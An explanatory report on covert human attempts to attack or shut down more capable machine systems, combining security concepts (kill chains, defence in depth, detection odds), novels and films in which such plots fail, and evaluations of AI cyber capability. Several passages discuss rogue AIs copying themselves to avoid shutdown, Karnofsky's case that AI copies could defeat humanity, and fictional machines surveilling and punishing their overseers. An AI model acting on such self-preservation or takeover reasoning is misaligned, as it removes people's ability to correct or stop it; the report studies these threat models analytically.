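# Secret human attacks on more capable machine systems, and why they tend to fail

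## What does a secret attack on a machine system involve?

A covert operation against a machine system is an attack or act of spying that works only if the target does not notice it in time to respond. This report concerns targets that outperform their attackers at the tasks that decide the contest, such as detecting intruders, planning, or finding flaws in software. The difference in those abilities is called the capability gap. Novelists and film-makers have told stories about such attacks since the 1940s, and the attacks usually fail. Security engineers and policy researchers now study parts of the problem. Some expect that a government may one day have to stop an AI that has escaped human control. Others worry about theft and sabotage of AI systems that work as their owners intend.

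### Attack, espionage, sabotage, infiltration

CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US government's cybersecurity agency, defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system's services, resources or information, or to compromise its integrity, availability or confidentiality, so a failed attempt still counts. Espionage breaches confidentiality, because the spy learns what the owner meant to keep secret but leaves the system running. Sabotage damages integrity or availability, so that the system gives wrong results or stops. Infiltration means getting a person or a program inside the organisation or network, and it can be used for espionage or sabotage.

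The US Department of Defense (1987) used "covert" for operations that hide who is behind them and "clandestine" for operations that are themselves hidden. Here "covert" includes both kinds, though hiding the operation matters more, because a target that detects the theft of its passwords can change them without identifying the thief.

### Who would try it

The most dramatic case is a government facing a rogue AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) uses "rogue AI" to mean a system that has come to operate outside human control, in ways its developers or users did not intend. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

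A rival state has different aims, and may want to copy another country's best AI or slow that country's project. In a report on protecting AI models from theft, RAND (2024) argues that AI companies have to plan for high-priority operations by nation-states, a threat that discussions of commercial security often leave out. The technical name for such an opponent is an advanced persistent threat. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* as an adversary with great expertise and resources that combines cyber, physical and deceptive methods, keeps trying over a long period and adapts to the defences it meets.

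Some attackers are insiders who use their legitimate access to carry out an attack, either for themselves or for someone else. For example, an engineer who has come to think a project is dangerous can corrupt a training run or carry files out of the building without breaking in. Testers also attack AI systems, because the owners ask them to. CISA's glossary uses the word "attacker" only for a party with malicious intent, so strictly a tester is not one, but the methods overlap, and a test can lose its value if the system recognises it as a test.

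Security engineers record such differences in a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. For example, a tester can keep trying after many failures, while a dissenting engineer probably gets only one attempt.

### Three targets

"Attacking the AI" can mean three different tasks. The simplest is attacking a model that runs on known hardware, such as a data centre whose address and owner are public. Someone with authority over the building can cut the power, and someone with access to the network can disconnect the model. Vermeer's study covers global measures and leaves out local ones like these, but he notes that local measures would probably be the better choice wherever the authorities can identify specific targets.

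A guarded AI project is a human organisation, with offices, employees, suppliers, code and documents. Much of what a spy would want is know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways of getting it, in nine categories, and notes that some of it can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. The spy's opponents in this case are mostly human guards and colleagues, even if they have help from machines.

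The hardest target is an AI that has copied itself onto many computers, some of which nobody has identified. Current models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as the news site Vox observes, and a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown could copy itself to any other servers it could reach. A model running in several data centres has not yet spread in this sense, because the company that operates it has a list of the machines and controls the accounts. Once the AI has copied itself to machines outside that list, the attackers have to identify those machines themselves.

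Evidence about one of these targets is a poor guide to the others. If a spy bribes an employee and steals a company's secrets, we learn that the spy can beat the company's guards, but we learn little about whether anyone could hide a plan from the machine. Similarly, knowing that a technician can switch off a server doesn't help us judge whether they could stop copies they have never heard of.

### Five things the operation needs

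US military doctrine breaks an attack into a "kill chain" of steps: find the target, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon, engage, and assess the effect. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, adapted this chain to computer intrusions. Its seven phases run from research on the victim, through building and delivering a malicious file, to remote control of the victim's machine and finally theft or damage. The process is called a chain because a failure at any step interrupts all of it.

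The list of seven phases suits a thief who wants documents. An operation to stop a capable machine must meet five needs, and the last matches none of those phases.

The attackers must *find the target*. This can be easy when the target is a company. Hutchins and colleagues describe intruders who collect names and email addresses from conference proceedings and mailing lists. Concealment, dispersal and decoys defeat the search. NIST's catalogue suggests keeping network addresses unpublished and changing them from time to time. If the target is an AI with many copies, the search fails if it misses any of them, even if every location it finds is correct.

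The attackers must *get access* physically, through a network or through a person. Between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed Martin's response team saw malicious files arrive mostly by email attachment, website and USB stick. Repairing known software flaws closes some of these routes. A stricter policy, which NIST calls "deny by default", blocks all network traffic except connections approved as essential. An employee can also stop an email attack by not opening the attachment.

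The attackers must *stay unnoticed* throughout the attack. An intruder's program usually has to contact a server that the intruder controls, and this leaves traces. NIST recommends watching for them and comparing the volume and type of outgoing traffic with what the organisation would expect. Human plotters also leave traces in their purchases, travel and what they say to friends.

The attackers must *do the damage*. Their usual obstacle is that they don't know the system well enough. They have seen it mostly from outside and can seldom rehearse on it, so a method that worked on a test machine may fail because the real system runs a different version of the software or has a spare unit that takes over when the main one stops.

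Last, they must *prevent recovery*. A spy doesn't need to, although the owner may still change the stolen secret and make it worthless. For a saboteur, this may be the hardest of the five because of what an AI model is made of.

### Weights, copies and backups

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers produced by training. Training a model costs far more than using it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and estimates that using models of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. To run the model, someone who has the weights needs only suitable hardware and the model's architecture, the fixed layout into which the numbers fit. A skilled thief might work out the architecture from the weights.

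Unlike a bunker or a general, an AI can be restored from a copy. If its weights are also stored in a second building, it can resume work as soon as a person or another program loads them onto new machines. Vermeer raises this possibility even for his most violent option, an electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions. If the AI restored itself from backups afterwards, it would face people who had wrecked their own power and communications. He also says that cutting connections could contain a rogue AI without eradicating it.

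Someone who steals a model copies its weights and leaves the originals in place, so the owner finds nothing missing. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. RAND concludes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. By the same reasoning, a saboteur would gain nothing by destroying particular copies.

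Copying has limits. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer slower and easier to spot. A copy can't run without suitable hardware. A backup also preserves only the state of the system on the day someone made it. If a saboteur corrupts the model and nobody notices until every backup contains the corruption, restoring from backup brings back the fault, but the saboteur has to stay hidden for much longer to achieve this.

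### The arithmetic of staying hidden

Suppose that meeting each of the five needs takes one step, and that each step has a 0.9 probability of going unnoticed. The probability that all five go unnoticed is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the probability for each step is 0.7, the result is about 0.17. For an even chance of going unnoticed throughout, the attackers need a probability of about 0.87 at each step. The steps need not be independent, as long as each figure is the probability that a step goes unnoticed given that the earlier ones did.

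Duration works the same way. Suppose the plotters must meet an informant inside the project every month, and each meeting has a 0.98 chance of staying hidden. The chance that all 36 meetings over three years stay hidden is 0.48. Meeting every three months instead would raise it to 0.78, provided each meeting is no riskier than before.

An attack is also less likely to succeed the more copies of an AI it must destroy. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying any given copy, and the chances are independent, the chance of destroying every copy is 37% for a hundred copies and about one in 23,000 for a thousand.

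All these inputs, including 0.9 and 0.98, are illustrative rather than measured. They show how quickly a plan's overall chance of success falls as steps are added, even when each step is likely to succeed.

An attacker whose failures go unnoticed can easily try again, but each attempt the target catches makes the next one harder. Four attempts at 0.17 each would give a 52% chance that at least one goes through unnoticed, but only if the target learns nothing from the failures. Hutchins and colleagues build their method on the assumption that defenders do learn. In their worked example, one group makes three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and, in the process, discover that the attackers hold a previously unknown exploit, a way of using a software flaw. In March the attackers return with new packaging and a new delivery route, which get past the earlier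 defences, but they reuse the exploit. By June the defenders have protections at most stages of the chain, and at least one protection has held every time.

### Defence in depth

Sensible defenders use several barriers, as when a bank keeps its vault behind a locked door in a building with a night watchman. NIST defines defence in depth as an information security strategy that integrates people, technology and operations to set up varied barriers across several layers of an organisation. Oman's official definition, included in Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, gives the purpose of the layers as guarding against the failure of any single component.

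If three layers each let 20% of attacks through, and their failures are independent, then 0.8% of attacks pass all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). More attacks get through if the layers share a flaw. Three monitoring programs that share a piece of faulty code may all miss the same attack, and in the worst case the three layers together let through the same 20% as one. If half of what each layer misses gets through because of a flaw all three share, about 10% of attacks pass, more than twelve times the rate with independent failures.

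An attacker facing many layers of defense should look for something they have in common, such as an administrator's account that they all trust or a supplier that made them all. This is one reason insiders are so dangerous. A capable machine that guards itself may also have this weakness. If copies of one model watch every layer, an input that fools one copy may fool the rest.

### One flaw, or every detector

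According to an old saying in computer security, the defender must succeed every time and the attacker only once. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, added a second saying, that the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to begin a response. A bigger operation leaves more signs, so someone is more likely to notice it. Practitioners still argue about this. Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, a post by someone who writes detection rules, dismisses the older saying as one that people often repeat without having investigated a real incident.

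The two sayings are compatible because they describe different stages of an attack. One flaw may be enough to get in, but a covert attacker then has to avoid every detector for as long as the work takes. Even weak detectors make this harder when there are many of them. If ten detectors each miss the intruder 90% of the time and fail independently, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten will miss him.

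In their Lockheed Martin paper, Hutchins and colleagues go further and claim that such intruders have "no inherent advantage over defenders". This follows from their model, in which defenders watch every phase and learn from every attempt, but many real defenders do neither. Bejtlich concedes that detection depends on how much of the network the security team can see, and that the team often does not own the computers. Hutchins and colleagues also cite press accounts of intruders who went undetected in networks at NASA and elsewhere and took rocket designs.

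Detection also has to come in time to stop the attack. A thief who copies a model's weights overnight has succeeded even if an alarm goes off the next morning. A saboteur who has to reach every backup must go undetected for months, and during that time any log, colleague or unusual spike in traffic could reveal the attack to the target. How much better a highly capable machine would be than a human security team at using those chances is a separate question, which depends on whether greater capability decides the outcome.

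## How do secret plots against machines end in novels and films?

These plots usually fail in novels and films, but for different reasons. Three well-known failures are in Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and Iain M. Banks's novel *Look to Windward* (2000). Universal's 1970 film of *Colossus* changes Jones's ending enough to need separate treatment. Sometimes the plotters fail because the machine is too intelligent, but more often they fail because it has missiles or a friend among them.

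### The inventor's beam

Short summaries of "With Folded Hands" tend to say that its heroes fire a beam at the robots' home planet and that the beam fails. The reason it fails comes near the end of the full story, which Moskowitz reprints in the anthology *Doorway Into Time*.

Small black robots called humanoids arrive in the town of Two Rivers and offer their services for free. Their one rule, the Prime Directive, is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They apply it so strictly that they soon confiscate sewing needles, footballs and sweets. Underhill, who sold simpler androids until the humanoids put him out of business, learns that his wife's new lodger, Sledge, invented them. Sledge built them on the distant planet Wing IV, where a single mechanical brain, the Central, controls every humanoid directly.

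Sledge is building a device on his kitchen table that can send a beam across more than a hundred light years. The beam should set off a nuclear reaction in the seas of Wing IV and destroy the Central, which would stop humanoids everywhere at once. The humanoids keep all people at least three light years from the Central, but the beam can reach it from his kitchen. Sledge thinks he can work in safety because he once built an exemption for himself into the machines, so they may not touch him, hinder him or enter a place where he is unless he asks them to. He also thinks they cannot suspect the device, because they are perfectly efficient at applying what they know but have no creativity, and nobody has built such a thing before.

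As a precaution, Sledge tells Underhill not to visit too often, and to pretend that he is growing fond of the humanoids and only killing time upstairs. Underhill is a poor actor. He makes sure the household's humanoid will be busy washing his wife's hair before he creeps down to his basement for tools, but he finds a second one standing behind him. Sledge then goes down with him and opens the locks with a small piece of palladium. They carry the tools out past a humanoid washing dishes, which seems to take no notice.

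When the device is ready, Sledge aims it while Underhill watches the robots across the alley, but they go on working. A humanoid then breaks through the locked door, disconnects the device and explains what went wrong. The Central has a shield against the beam, because the humanoids learned about such shields from a man who once came to Wing IV to kill Sledge. They have known about the project from the start, since their senses are now keener than Sledge made them. They let him finish because they wanted the process. Their power plants run on scarce heavy metals, and Sledge has shown them how to draw unlimited power from lighter atoms. The Prime Directive also overrides his exemption.

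Sledge should have known about the exemption. When he had tried to alter the Directive at the Central years earlier, the humanoids had ignored his immunity, overpowered him and put him on a ship. He and Underhill also made a more understandable mistake, which was to take each uneventful day as confirmation that they were undetected. The humanoids had a reason to wait, so the one at the sink would have gone on washing dishes whether or not it had noticed the tools.

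The man who came to kill Sledge had run a much better covert operation. He got past the search beams and automatic weapons in a shielded plane, left it on a glacier and crossed fresh lava on foot. Wearing a net of fine wire that hid him from the machines, he walked through their city and into Sledge's office. There he shouted that he had come to set men free, which gave Sledge a second to drop behind the desk. His first shot then revealed him to the humanoids. He had also picked the wrong target, because the humanoids no longer needed Sledge by then.

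His failure made every later attack harder. The humanoids erased his memory of the attempt and kept the net. They decided their defences were inadequate and began moving the whole human population off the planet. Sledge later tried three times to return with an armed ship, but patrols challenged him each time before he came within range, and the last time they took the ship and his weapons. He also published his science on several worlds so that others could resist, but each time the humanoids arrived too soon. Hutchins and colleagues describe the same process in computer intrusions, where defenders learn from a blocked attack what to guard against next.

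The shield alone was enough to defeat the beam. Surveillance may have been the deeper cause of the failure, but Williamson leaves open whether the humanoids adapted the assassin's screen to stop Sledge's beam. If they did so while watching him build it, the plan might have worked in a kitchen that was really private. If the screen already stopped the beam, the plan was hopeless from the start, even if nobody watched him.

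### Missiles and maintenance

In *Colossus*, the scientist Charles Forbin designs a computer to control America's nuclear weapons. The machine, sealed inside the Rocky Mountains, discovers that the Soviet Union has built a counterpart called Guardian and asks to be connected to it. The two computers soon exchange mathematics that no human can follow. When the alarmed governments cut the line, each machine launches a missile and refuses to stop the other's until the line is restored. From then on the machines rule by threat, and Colossus keeps Forbin under surveillance with cameras and microphones.

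Forbin still has to talk to his colleagues, so he pretends to be having an affair with one of them, Cleo Markham. This gets them some time without surveillance, and she carries messages between him and the rest of the team. In the film the pretence turns into a real romance.

The main plan is also the same in both versions. Forbin cannot reach the computer because he designed the installation to keep everyone out. In the film, the computer has its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. Forbin concludes that he can attack only its weapons, so technicians are to disarm the missiles a few at a time under cover of routine work.

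The novel and the film end this plot differently. In Jones's novel, Forbin agrees on the plan with Guardian's designer, Kupri, whom the computers later have killed. Technicians disable warheads during ordinary maintenance until Colossus detects the tampering at an American site and detonates the warhead in its silo. It then fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles to punish the Americans. Forbin begs Colossus to kill him. It tells him that he will come to respect and even love it, and the book ends with Forbin doubting this.

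The film's conspirators plan to replace every detonation trigger with a fake over three years. One of the programmers also proposes a quicker attack, in which the team will try to overload the computer by feeding it a modified version of an ordinary test program during routine maintenance. The overload fails, and Colossus has the programmers responsible executed outside their workplace and names their replacements. Meanwhile, it has ordered both governments to aim their missiles at countries it does not yet control. The conspirators are delighted, because the work gives technicians a reason to open many missiles at once. Colossus then announces in a worldwide broadcast that it has been observing the disarmament, and it detonates two missiles, killing thousands, though Los Angeles survives in this version.

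The false affair hides the plotters' conversations, but they also have to hide the physical work of disarming the missiles, which is harder. Somebody has to open a warhead and change a part, and Colossus controls the warheads. In both versions, Colossus detects the tampering.

Colossus can also punish a plot that has partly succeeded. If the film's technicians had worked at a steady pace and stayed hidden for two of their three years, a third of the missiles would still have worked, and Colossus needed only one to destroy a city. The plotters therefore gained very little until the work was almost complete, and if Colossus discovered them before then, it could kill thousands of people. They also couldn't safely give up halfway, because the warheads they had already fitted with false triggers would remain in their silos as evidence.

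### The agent who forgot

In Banks's *Look to Windward*, very powerful artificial intelligences called Minds largely run a civilisation called the Culture. The attackers are Chelgrians, aliens who fought a civil war caused by the Culture's interference. A high-ranking priest recruits Major Quilan, who lost his wife in that war and no longer wants to live, for a suicide mission to destroy the Mind that runs an enormous artificial world.

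Quilan's cover story is that he has come to persuade a famous exiled composer to return home. A device inside his body lets him place wormholes, tunnels through space that his side can use to deliver weapons. The device also stores the personality of Huyler, a long-dead admiral who acts as his handler.

The Mind could read Quilan's thoughts, so the conspirators blank out his memory of the mission, and he gets it back only when he reaches the target. This precaution is sensible, and it works for Quilan's part of the plan. He reaches the hub and puts the wormholes in place. The Mind knows about the plan anyway, because Huyler is a double agent for the Culture.

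The planners blanked Quilan's memory, so someone else had to know the plan in order to guide him, and the mission depended on that handler's loyalty. This protected them against the Mind's most unusual ability, but the attack failed through a kind of treachery that human intelligence services have practised for centuries.

Banks misleads his readers about why the plot fails. In a subplot, a Culture scholar far away finds hints of the conspiracy and tries to send a warning, so readers expect him to stop the attack. One of the conspirators kills him before he can send it. Huyler, by contrast, gets a new body and a post as ambassador.

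The Mind never finds out where the other ends of the wormholes lead. It suspects that the Chelgrians' unknown helpers were other Minds of the Culture, who wanted an attack to keep their own side from growing complacent. If it is right, the Chelgrians lost even with allies as capable as their target. The Mind chooses to die in the end because it is haunted by what it did in an earlier war, and it offers to take Quilan with it. The Culture later sends an assassin to kill the priest and his closest associates.

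### Do these defeats need a superior mind?

The plots fail for four reasons, and in most cases a less intelligent opponent could have defeated them in the same way.

| Cause of failure | Where it appears | What the machine needed |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | The humanoids follow Sledge's work; Colossus detects tampering with its missiles | Sensors in the right places, and enough attention to use them |
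| Control of retaliation | Colossus destroys cities or detonates warheads | Weapons that its opponents could not take away |
| Hardened design | The Central has a shield; Colossus has a sealed site and, in the film, its own reactor | Good engineering, which people did for Colossus |
| Betrayal by a person | Huyler reports to the Culture | Somebody willing to change sides |

Colossus could have kept power with far less intelligence. People gave it the missiles and deliberately made its control irreversible, because the President thought an unemotional machine would be safer than a politician. A simple alarm on each warhead, wired to a simple launch mechanism, would have defeated Forbin's plan in much the same way. Intelligence helped Colossus make demands and choose its punishments.

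The Central's shield took more skill. But the humanoids copied it from a screen that a human had designed and worn, so humans were capable of the engineering.

The surveillance in Williamson's story is harder for human police to match, mainly because of its scale. Secret police can listen to a suspect's kitchen, but they cannot keep a competent officer in every kitchen in the country. The humanoids can, and each of them knows at once what all the others are doing. Even their best trick, letting Sledge finish his work, is used by human detectives, who leave a gang alone until it leads them to the stolen goods.

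*Look to Windward* is the only work discussed here in which the target has a power no human organisation could imitate. The target can read thoughts, but the plotters manage to neutralise this ability.

The capability gap is still relevant. A more capable machine could place its sensors better, understand sooner what an odd purchase was for, and find the one conspirator who might accept an offer. But these stories don't depend on such feats. If they are any guide, plotters have more reason to worry about ordinary guards and disloyal friends than about the machine's superior intelligence.

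### The problem from Mars

Jones let the humans win in his sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974). Five years later, an even more advanced Colossus on the Isle of Wight has abolished war and poverty, and a growing sect worships it as a god. Its secret police hunt an underground group called the Fellowship, and the penalty for acting against the machine is beheading. Forbin has accepted Colossus and serves as its Director of Staff, but Cleo, now his wife, belongs to the Fellowship.

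On a secluded beach, she picks up a radio message from Mars. The senders know that she is a member of the Fellowship and offer to help destroy Colossus. They ask for a circuit diagram of one of its input terminals and a sample of the information that people feed into it. The head of the Fellowship, Edward Blake, can supply both because he is also Colossus's Director of Input.

The sect soon arrests Cleo, and Colossus sends her to Tahiti for three months as a subject in one of its brutal experiments on human emotion. Blake, now also under suspicion, tells Forbin what is happening to her, and Forbin agrees to take her place. He travels in disguise to Newfoundland and then to Central Park in New York, where he receives a mathematical problem that he cannot understand. He passes it to Blake, who enters it. While Forbin talks to Colossus, it begins to make mistakes in its speech and then breaks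 down.

The film's programmers had tried the same route, using their legitimate access to feed Colossus a test program that looked like routine input. Colossus survived that program, which human programmers had written, whereas Blake's input came from beings who understood such machines far better than he did. The next section considers whether a weaker attacker could devise this kind of input for a real system without such help.

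An operation against a capable machine needs five things, and the Fellowship can manage two of them alone. Everyone knows where Colossus is, and Blake's job gives him access. The Fellowship does less well at staying unnoticed. The sect catches Cleo, and the plan survives only because somebody else can finish it. He is the one man who can travel on the Fellowship's behalf, and he is loyal to Colossus until it drives him away by sending his wife to Tahiti.

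The Martians supply the means of damaging Colossus, for their own reasons. As Colossus breaks down, it tries to warn Forbin about a threat from space that it had been preparing to meet. Blake has begun to seize power, using automated warships that Colossus kept for public entertainment, when two objects leave the orbit of Mars and head for Earth. A voice on the radio tells Forbin that they are coming and that he must not restart Colossus, so a restart is evidently possible. Colossus will stay off only if people choose not to restart it, and they have much less reason to make that choice now that the Martians are on their way.

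### Did psychic powers beat the humanoids?

*The Humanoids* (1949), Williamson's longer sequel to "With Folded Hands", has a reputation as the book in which psychic powers defeat the robots. McCaffery described it that way in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), and Williamson agreed that the idea for the conclusion had come from John W. Campbell, his editor at the magazine *Astounding*. Campbell was interested in Joseph Rhine's experiments on psychic phenomena at Duke University and suggested that Williamson look into them. Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and said he was half persuaded for a few days.

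His plot is much less cheerful than its reputation. A government physicist, Clay Forester, joins a small band of rebels who can read minds, see distant events or move objects by thought. One of them, a girl named Jane Carter, can transport herself and others across the universe in an instant. This solves the problem that defeated Sledge's armed ship, because she and Forester can appear on Wing IV without meeting a patrol. They plan to change or remove the Prime Directive.

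However, Frank Ironsmith, Forester's junior colleague, has turned traitor and helped the humanoids design a second brain that works by the same psychic forces. Forester tries three times to destroy it and narrowly fails each time. He then learns that his powers do not work for destructive or hateful purposes. The humanoids alter his mind, and he wakes thirty years later, content, with no idea why he resisted.

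By ordinary standards this is another failure, caused by betrayal and the nature of the weapon. As with the assassin's net, people bring a new technique to the fight and the humanoids acquire it. Williamson told McCaffery that he had started the book partly convinced that nothing could ever destroy a perfect machine. He had intended a tragic ending, told from the point of view of people whom the humanoids had brainwashed into thinking they were happy, but he admitted that it came out ambiguous. He saw reviews from about fifty newspapers, and no two reviewers read the ending the same way.

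Some of them may have taken Forester's happiness at face value, which is easy to do when the narrator shares it. On that reading, the novel is about people who stop wanting to fight, and it still doesn't contain a successful attack.

### A trap that closes in a tenth of a second

The heroes of *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) do defeat their enemy, an AI called the Entity that is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals. According to GamesRadar's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning ending explained*, the Entity quickly takes the arsenals of North Korea, Israel, France and Pakistan, then those of Russia, China and the United Kingdom, leaving only the United States in control of its own weapons.

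SlashFilm's *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning Ending Explained* describes a trap that the secret agent Ethan Hunt and his team set for the Entity, an AI. The trap has three parts: the Entity's source code, which Hunt recovers from a submarine; a malicious program called the "poison pill"; and a data drive that Luther, a member of the team, built in secret before his death. The Entity plans to start a nuclear war and shelter from it in a doomsday vault deep under South Africa. Gabriel, a human enemy who has guessed this plan, forces Hunt to fetch the source code to give Gabriel leverage over the Entity, but he doesn't know about the drive.

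ComingSoon's *Mission: Impossible 8 Ending* says that Hunt joins the source code to the poison pill in mid-air, and his colleague Grace then pulls the drive out of the vault's computer with the Entity inside it. The world suffers a short blackout, but no nuclear war follows. GamesRadar and ComingSoon both put the margin for error at 100 milliseconds. People usually need a fifth of a second or more to react to a light, so Grace can't wait for a signal and has to guess the right moment. SlashFilm quotes the odds as "one in a trillion".

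Hunt's team also depends heavily on something from outside the contest. The submarine holds a copy of the Entity's code that the Entity has failed to destroy or make useless. Without it, the poison pill has nothing to act on. A government facing a real rogue AI might have something comparable if the developer had kept the original weights and code. But knowing how the system began wouldn't by itself let the government reach all of its copies.

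The screenwriters solve the problem of finding every copy of the Entity by giving it a reason to gather itself in a single vault at a time its enemies can predict. It leaves no copies elsewhere, so its enemies don't have to search for them, which would have been the most difficult part of the operation.

### Stories as evidence

We can't tell from these endings how often such a plot would work. Williamson told McCaffery that he begins with a theme and then builds the plot. In his notes for "With Folded Hands", the theme was that the perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive, so Sledge could hardly have won. Williamson also traced the humanoids' smothering care to his first years on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother kept him in a crib for too long because she feared scorpions and mountain lions. The story's total surveillance is based more on that experience than on any study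 of what machines can detect.

He also said that once a story is under way, its author may choose "the least probable event rather than the most probable" to surprise readers. He considered most science fiction writers closer to stage magicians than to prophets.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a related problem "good-story bias" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. People judge which futures are realistic partly from films and novels, which show futures that make good entertainment. A film in which humanity dies suddenly, without warning or a fight, would be dull, so nobody makes it, and that future then seems less realistic than a war against robots.

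Fiction about secret plots is biased against both undramatic failures and undramatic successes. Nobody would film a conspiracy that collapses on its second day because somebody used a company email account, or a technician who notices that a program is misbehaving and switches off the server. Both could be more common than anything in Williamson or Jones. The many failures and occasional victories in fiction are therefore no reason to think that real plots usually fail or to hope that they will succeed.

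Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, made the broader case in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He objected to people citing *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in discussions of AI as though the films were past cases. A forecaster should spread probability over many outcomes, but a storyteller has to pick one and fill it with detail. He thought a film could distort the discussion even among people who know it is invented, because they start from its scenario and don't move far enough away from it.

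Experts also treat novels as descriptions of real AI. Frederik Pohl, Jack Williamson's friend and collaborator, reported that Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, considered Williamson's *The Humanoids* the best non-technical description so far of how real artificial intelligence was likely to operate. Minsky may have been right, but the support for his view came from what he knew about computers, and the novel added only a vivid example.

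A good but limited reply to Yudkowsky is that a story can expose a hidden assumption in a plan, even though it doesn't show how likely the plan is to work. Suppose a planner is certain that the target hasn't noticed, because it hasn't reacted. Sledge's kitchen is a counterexample, in which the target has noticed but has a good reason to wait. Williamson made it up, but one coherent case is enough to show that the planner's conclusion isn't certain. The planner now needs real-world evidence that this particular target would react at once if it noticed.

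*Colossus* undermines the assumption that plotters can simply stop if things go badly. In *Look to Windward*, the weak assumption is that a secret is safe once the agent has forgotten it.

Some of the lessons depend on impossible science. A simple check is to remove the invented device from the story and see whether the lesson still holds. Sledge's mistake is still a useful lesson, since a target could let a plotter finish almost any invention the target wanted for itself. The weakness of Forbin's plan also remains, because real missiles can carry sensors. Forester's journey to Wing IV depends on the device, because without teleportation he would face the patrol ships again. The Martian problem falls in between, because Jones gives no reason to believe that such an input exists but raises a question that engineers can test.

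Several of these stories can also lead readers to assume, without noticing, that a machine exists in only one place. The Central stands on one planet, and Colossus sits first in one mountain range and then on one island. Even the Entity, which begins everywhere, ends up in a single drive. The plot needs a place where the hero can arrive, and a backup copy in another building would undo the ending. A planner who had learned about the problem from these stories would look for a single site, and might not think to ask how many copies there were.

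## Can a weaker attacker beat a more capable system?

A weaker attacker can sometimes beat a more capable system, although two well-known arguments about AI imply that people on their own should lose to a machine that outperforms them. By that reasoning, Blake needed an ally in *The Fall of Colossus*, where he breaks the machine with a problem that Martians wrote for him. But in experiments with the board game Go, researchers trained a program that human amateurs can beat, and it defeated the strongest publicly available Go program almost every time.

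### The case that capability decides

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asks who would win if AI systems with human-like skill at research and planning joined forces against humanity. He sets aside why they would do so. He argues that the machines could win without being cleverer than people, because there would be so many of them.

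Running a model takes far less computation than training it, so a developer who has just trained one already has the hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ calculations to train the first human-level system and 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run it. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run about 300 million copies for one year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware. These inputs come from a rough forecast for a system arriving around 2036, but even if the result is ten times too high, 30 million skilled workers would outnumber any security service.

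Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more on the quality of the machine's thinking. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that we can predict the winner of such a contest without predicting the moves. A beginner playing a top chess program can be sure he will lose, even though he would need to be about as good as the program to foresee how. On this view, the fact that nobody can describe how a superintelligence would win doesn't show that it would lose.

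Together, the two arguments assume that the machine has greater numbers, speed, coordination and foresight. Both are mainly about a machine that attacks people, but the same advantages would help it defend itself. With enough copies, it could read every log. It could react to an intruder within seconds, and the other copies could know at once whatever one copy noticed, as Williamson's humanoids do. With enough foresight, it would have closed an intruder's route before anyone tried it.

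Karnofsky thinks that even if people switched off servers, a large population of machines would find somewhere safe to run, for example by recruiting people to rent servers for them. He grants that the shutdowns would make things harder for the machines, and he calls his account of how they might find safe places to run speculative.

### What AI systems did to test networks in 2026

The best public evidence about these premises comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It gives models puzzles in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a program. It also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must link many such steps together.

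AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's new model solved expert-level puzzles 73% of the time. A year earlier, no model had solved any puzzle at that level. The model was also the first to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company. AISI thinks the attack would take a person 20 hours, and the model completed it in three of ten attempts. A month later the model completed it in six of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). It had also completed another simulation, built around an industrial control system, that it had failed to complete in April.

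AISI tracks progress in AI cyber capability by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, or nearly threefold and nearly sixfold growth per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

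AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still took control of the research network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours, apparently for a faster run. It also reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

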